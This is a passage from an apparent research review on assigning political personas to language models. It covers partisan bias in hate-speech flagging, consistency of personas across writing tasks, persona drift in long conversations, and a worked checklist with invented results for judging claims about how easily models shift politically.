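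In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever side the posts attacked. In the two larger models, each side was better at detecting attacks on its own camp. The researchers also report odds ratios, which compare the odds that left-wing and right-wing personas flag a post. For Llama 3.1 70B and attacks on liberals, the ratio is

(0.696/0.304) / (0.510/0.490) ≈ 2.2

and for attacks on conservatives it is about 0.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

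Civelli and colleagues suggest that the partisan pattern grows with model size, but three models from two families are too few to establish this. The personas also differed between models, because each model's own PCT scores determined which ones were selected. The Reddit set contained no harmless posts, so it cannot show whether a persona recognised hate better or just flagged more posts of that kind.

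The two moderation studies largely agree on the type of text they both tested. Both found fairly small effects on hate speech against groups such as women or Muslims. Only Civelli and colleagues tested attacks on political groups, and pooling those posts would have hidden much of what they found. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between left-wing and right-wing personas was 18.6 points for attacks on liberals and 7.7 points in the opposite direction for attacks on conservatives. In an equal mix of the two, the gap would be only about 5.5 points.

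### Essays, posts and short conversations

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested whether a persona shows the same politics in different kinds of writing. They gave five open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) a persona for each quadrant of the Political Compass Test. The models answered the questionnaire, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single questions and took part in short conversations. GPT-4o judged the politics of all the output except the questionnaire answers.

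Inconsistency is measured as entropy, which is 0 if every answer receives the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. In Llama 3.3 70B, political personas scored 0.40, compared with 0.23 for occupations and 0.07 for happy or sad personas. In Qwen 2.5 32B, political personas scored 0.41, but the standard deviation across tasks was 0.46, so the model must have been very consistent in some tasks and very inconsistent in others.

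Single questions accounted for much of the inconsistency, because the models often answered them without expressing a political view, and Reusens and colleagues counted these neutral replies as inconsistent. That is reasonable if the persona is meant to show its politics in every reply, but a socialist can answer a question about the weekend without mentioning politics. Reporting neutral replies separately from those that contradict the persona's politics would show whether the persona had failed or politics had not come up.

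### Long conversations

*Persistent Personas?* found that models gradually return towards their default behaviour in long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises the explanation Li and colleagues proposed, which involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They suggest that as the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text and loses influence.

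Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of three open models and found that they moved away from the default assistant most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and remained stable in conversations about coding. A political persona that is stable during a coding session may therefore still drift in a political argument.

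Default political positions seem steadier, at least over a few turns. Khetan and Khetan ran four-stage role-plays with eight models that had no ideological persona. Between the first and last stages, the average position moved by only 0.61 points on a 200-point scale. Grok moved the most, 8.44 points to the right. Because these models had no assigned persona, the result does not show that an assigned one would be equally stable.

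*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the same questions before and during a conversation. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates its distance from the first answer. For politics, a questionnaire score would be more informative. "Taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject, and the distance doesn't show whether the model has moved left or right. Researchers could ask the questions in separate copies of the conversation at, say, turns 0, 10 and 20, so that earlier test answers don't influence later ones.

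Researchers can tell a fading persona from sycophancy by choosing which user the model talks to. Suppose a model with a left-wing default has a moderately right-wing persona and talks to someone much further right. The model should move left if the persona fades and right if it starts agreeing with the user.

Assistants that build a profile of the user should also be tested for whether they keep it stable, because a single remark should not rewrite it. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) introduces PERSIST, a benchmark with three phases. The user first states stable facts, then gives ambiguous or temporary hints, and finally pressures the model to abandon the earlier facts. In a political version, a user might explain why they support trade unions, complain about a train strike the next day and then insist that the assistant has misjudged them. The assistant should keep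 the original profile after the complaint and ask for clarification if the user's views remain unclear.

### A checklist applied to one claim

Suppose a researcher claims that model A is easier to move right than model B because the same right-wing persona lowered A's economic score on 8values by 40 points and B's by 25. The table applies the checks to this claim, using invented results.

| Check | Result | What it means for the claim |
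|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A starts at 75 and B at 45 | A covers 40/75 = 53% of the distance to the right-wing end and B covers 25/45 = 56% |
| Neutral persona | It moves A 6 points right and B 1 point | Measured from there, A covers 34/69 = 49% and B 24/44 = 55% |
| Refusals | Neither model refuses any questions | Missing answers do not explain the difference |
| "Neutral" answers without a persona | 5% for A, 80% for B | A mostly changed sides, while B mostly began to take sides |
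| Five wordings of the persona | A covers 3 percentage points less than B, with a 95% interval from 14 less to 8 more | There is no clear difference between the models |
| Left-wing persona | A covers 60% of the distance to the left-wing end and B 58% | Neither model is much easier to move right than left |
| Second questionnaire | On the PCT, A moves from -6 to +2 and B from 0 to +5 | Both cover 50% of the distance to +10 |
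| New statements | A covers 35% and B 55% | A's shift may depend partly on familiar questions |
| Free writing | 30% of A's essays and 45% of B's argue for the right | The ranking is reversed outside the questionnaire |

The researcher can still report that the persona moved A more points than B on 8values, but should include the model versions and test date and add that A started further left. The results don't support the claim that A is easier to move right. The last two checks weakly suggest that B is easier to move. The researcher could test this with more new statements and essays on other subjects.
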